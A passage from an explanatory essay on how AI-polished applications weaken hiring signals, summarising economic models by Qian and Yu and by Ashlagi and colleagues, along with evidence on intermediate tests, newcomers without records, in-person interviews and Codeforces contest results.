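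Even if all applicants had equal access to a generator, the letter might not work as a signal. In the model, a better applicant always has a head start because reporting the truth takes no effort. If a generator writes an equally good letter for everyone, that head start disappears, and strong and weak candidates again need the same effort to produce one.

An employer that hires on the record alone also turns away good candidates. In the numerical example, its average hire is worth 2.75 to it, compared with 2.5 if it picked at random and 3.52 if it were fully informed. It rejects 44% of the people a fully informed employer would hire, because their records are below the cut-off.

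### Two tracks

Qian and Yu's remedy is to hire people with strong records without asking them for a report, and to let some of the others qualify through a demanding report. If the employer in the example sets the bar for these reports at 2, even the best polisher needs a true quality of about 0.59, and worse polishers need more or can't reach the bar at all. About 12% of the applicants with weaker records pass, and those who pass have an average quality of 0.86. To make room for them, the employer raises its record cut-off from 0.5 to 0.57. The average value of a hire rises from 2.75 to 2.92.

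The bar works because it is close to the limit of what the best polisher could fake, but it also shuts out good candidates who polish badly. The people who pass put in, on average, effort equal to about 80% of what the job is worth to them, and their combined effort uses up two-thirds of the employer's gain. Fewer applicants pass the second track as polishing skill becomes more unequal. With ten times the spread, and a bar raised to match, only about 1.2% of the applicants without direct offers would pass.

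Under further conditions, Qian and Yu prove that this simple scheme gets nearly all the benefit that any rule could still get from reports when the spread is large. But the employer has to know the upper limit of polishing skill among people with similar records, and each better AI model raises that limit. If there is no upper limit, the second track offers no gain of the same order, and the record alone does about as well.

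The employer may also ask for reports it doesn't need, since the burden falls on applicants. Qian and Yu describe a case where requiring a report doesn't change who gets hired but leaves successful applicants with almost none of the job's value. The employer would lose nothing by dropping the requirement. This is relevant to compulsory cover letters and perhaps to résumés. Barth (2026), in *AI is devaluing resumes, masking identify top talent, research finds*, reports a survey of 998 hiring leaders in which only a third were very confident that résumés reflect candidates' true skills, though two-thirds of employers used them for screening. Criteria, which sells tests that might replace résumés, helped run the survey.

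### When polishing skill goes with job skill

The model depends mostly on the assumption that polishing skill is unrelated to job skill, and Qian and Yu acknowledge that existing studies don't test it directly. If good workers are also good polishers, a polished report is evidence of ability, and an employer that ignores it loses useful information. The two skills seem likely to go together in jobs that consist largely of getting good work out of AI. If AI instead helps the weakest applicants most, as some studies of writing have found, a polished report could be a bad sign.

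Cowgill and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment. Experts gained more than non-experts among writers from non-English-speaking countries, but less among the rest. An employer with applicants from many countries could therefore go wrong by always ignoring polish or always rewarding it. The 2026 paper *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* finds that the evaluators' preference is independent of candidate quality, so an applicant might do better just by choosing a different chatbot.

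The model also assumes that the record is true. But the more an employer relies on work history, the more valuable a stolen identity with a good career becomes, and the more certain the employer needs to be that the applicant is the person who had that career.

### An inexpensive test in the middle

*Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy, 2026) studies a similar problem and proposes collecting new evidence. 冷眸 (2026) summarised the draft on the Chinese business site Huxiu in *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* ("Can the labour market still function in the age of AI?"). In the model, applicants either have experience or don't, and either suit the job or don't. The employer sees experience clearly but learns about suitability only from application materials, which become less reliable as AI use spreads. A full evaluation costs money, so the employer has to decide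 whom to evaluate.

Suppose a full evaluation costs $1,000 and reliably identifies suitable people, each of whom is worth $5,000 to the employer. Evaluating an applicant is worth the cost if their chance of being suitable is above 20%. The chance is 40% for experienced applicants and 15% for newcomers. If 60% of suitable newcomers and 20% of unsuitable ones can write a strong letter, a newcomer who sends one has about a 35% chance of being suitable and is evaluated. Once everyone can write that letter, the chance for every newcomer is 15% again, so none are evaluated, while experienced applicants still are.

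If the employer adds a short $100 test that 80% of suitable newcomers and 20% of unsuitable ones pass, those who pass have a 41% chance of being suitable. The employer therefore interviews them and gains about $210 for each newcomer it tests. If AI lets more unsuitable people pass, the gain shrinks but stays positive until about 45% of them pass.

The employer's choice can also leave employers and newcomers worse off overall. If the job is worth $3,000 to the newcomer who gets it, an evaluation benefits the two sides combined whenever the chance of suitability is above 12.5%. Newcomers have a 15% chance, but the employer counts only its own gain and doesn't evaluate them. 冷眸 warns against inferring real rejection or unemployment rates from the model, whose most dramatic results hold only under specific conditions.

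Unlike Qian and Yu's second track, the intermediate test requires a new assessment, so it costs more but depends less on what people can polish. The test has to be relevant to the job, affordable, and hard for AI to take on the candidate's behalf. AI interviews are the obvious choice on price, but Aka and colleagues' experiments do not show whether candidates can get through such interviews with hidden help. A short supervised test would be safer but more expensive.

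John Hempton's investment firm, Bronte, already used something like an intermediate test. *AI and hiring* (Hempton, 2026) describes its policy of interviewing everyone who had a reasonable claim to the job and sent a CV that was in any way personalised. Most interviews lasted about five minutes. The firm wanted intelligence and curiosity rather than financial credentials, so the small effort of personalising a CV was enough to earn plausible applicants an interview. Interviewing 50 of them takes about four hours, but interviewing 500 takes about 42. A pool of 500 is now easy to imagine because software can do the personalising.

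### People without a record

Established workers gain when employers trust records more than performance, as employers on Freelancer.com began to do after the AI Bid Writer arrived. People with well-known former employers and helpful former colleagues also gain, as do facilitators who rent out identities. The people who lose the most are newcomers, career changers, people returning after a long absence, and immigrants whose former employers are hard to check.

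Their loss grows if many employers do the same. Each employer would like to hire people whom another firm has already tried out. 冷眸 points out that if firms hire only people with proven ability, the economy may stop producing them. No single employer bears the consequences, so none has much reason to change.

Some of the trouble newcomers face comes from lower demand, which better hiring tests would not fix. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired fewer technical staff, with the drop mainly in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Firms posted fewer job advertisements but kept them up for as long as before, which suggests that they wanted fewer people, not that they had more trouble finding them.

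Grades are the usual substitute for a work history, but AI may have made them a weaker signal of what a candidate knows. For *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work*, Goutham and Gu (2026) interviewed 23 engineering and computing students and recent graduates in India, where companies recruiting on campus set minimum grades and use online tests that mostly forbid AI. Participants described using AI to get through coursework, sometimes without learning the material. The sample is small and mostly from Chennai, so it can't establish how common this is.

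Contacts are the other substitute. Goutham and Gu cite a survey by Armstrong and Metaxa of 448 computer science students at three Philadelphia universities, in which only referrals and family income predicted job offers. Practising for coding tests, which is free, did not predict them.

Recommendations can help newcomers more fairly if people without good connections can get them too. In Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton economist Judd Kessler describes an experiment in which he and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young people a short letter from their summer job supervisor. Access to a letter raised employment by 4.5% over the next year and earnings by 4.9% over four years. Kessler argues that it doesn't matter whether the supervisor uses AI to write the letter, because its value lies in the supervisor's willingness to stand by it. Employers still need to check that the supervisor is real,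 since the North Korean team that Nisos studied supplied its own referees.

### What the return to the office reveals

Some employers pay to fly candidates in even though they could interview them by video for free, so they evidently think a video interview isn't enough. Meeting face to face ties the answers to a particular person, which no earlier step in a remote hire does reliably.

Google and McKinsey still use remote steps to decide whom to meet in person. They probably find remote evidence good enough to cut a long list but no longer good enough for the final decision. If they thought letters, tests and video calls had become worthless, they would knowingly be flying in an almost random sample of applicants. This is only moderate evidence about the signals themselves, because employers can be wrong on both points and McKinsey's rule had another purpose.

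Better evidence that supervised tests still work comes from programming contests. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that does not police AI use, and looked for habits that suggest AI help, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs of AI help after ChatGPT's release had smaller gains in skill ratings, by about 18 points or 6%. Among people who had also qualified for supervised contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. For those who had started in the AI era and reached the university contest, a larger shift towards AI-like practice went with somewhat higher team scores. The contests distinguished people who had learned with AI from people who had relied on it to solve problems for them, although their practice records looked alike. Yao inferred AI use from habits and did not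 assign it at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these results.

In-person rounds also change who does well. In academic hiring, *In Living Color* found that in-person screening reduced the advantage of candidates from prestigious programmes and with well-connected advisers, whereas relying on the record has the opposite effect. But candidates whose native language is very different from English got worse placements. They may be some of the people whom ChatGPT helped to show their expertise in writing, so an employer that replaces letters with meetings could take away that gain.

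Kessler suggests that a candidate can also volunteer to interview in person as a costly signal of interest. But the trip costs a mildly curious local candidate less than a keen one 2,000 miles away.

### Whether the signals collapsed

A signal has collapsed when strong and weak candidates send it equally often, so employers learn nothing from it. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) shows that AI can cause this, but only if employers leave their tests unchanged. A test of only routine work stops separating strong candidates from weak ones once AI can do that work. Adding problems that need more original thought can once again make the test harder for weak candidates than for strong ones.

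Tailored letters on Freelancer.com come closest to collapse as a signal of a worker's quality, since better letters no longer went with better work. Employers still gave them some weight, however, and the market did not collapse, with about the same share of jobs being filled.

Scores on standard coding puzzles that candidates solve at home without supervision are probably a weaker hiring signal now, since current models can solve most of these puzzles. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well such scores predicted job performance before and after ChatGPT, so this is an inference from what the models can do. Résumé claims have also weakened by an unknown amount, but they were always easy to inflate, and employers can still check many of them.

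Spoken answers on video are a weaker signal than they were, but still a useful one. If between a tenth and a third of candidates secretly use AI, most still answer for themselves, and interviewers can catch some of the others by asking about their own work. Seeing a candidate's face live has lost less value as a signal than the publicity suggests, because confirmed face swaps seem to be rare.

Home addresses and identity documents sent as files failed badly in the North Korean cases, but those failures began before ChatGPT and had more to do with remote hiring than with AI. Platform reviews and work history now matter more to employers. A supervised, in-person skills test is still about as hard to fake as it was in 2019.

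Whether this lasts also depends on how people learn. *Performance Manipulation* argues that AI would make strong and weak workers permanently indistinguishable only if it improved faster than it sped up human learning. In the evidence so far, the effect on learning depends on how people use the tools. Yao cites an experiment in which high school students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface scored 48% higher in maths practice but 17% lower in exams taken without it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers also did better in practice, and their exam grades did not fall.
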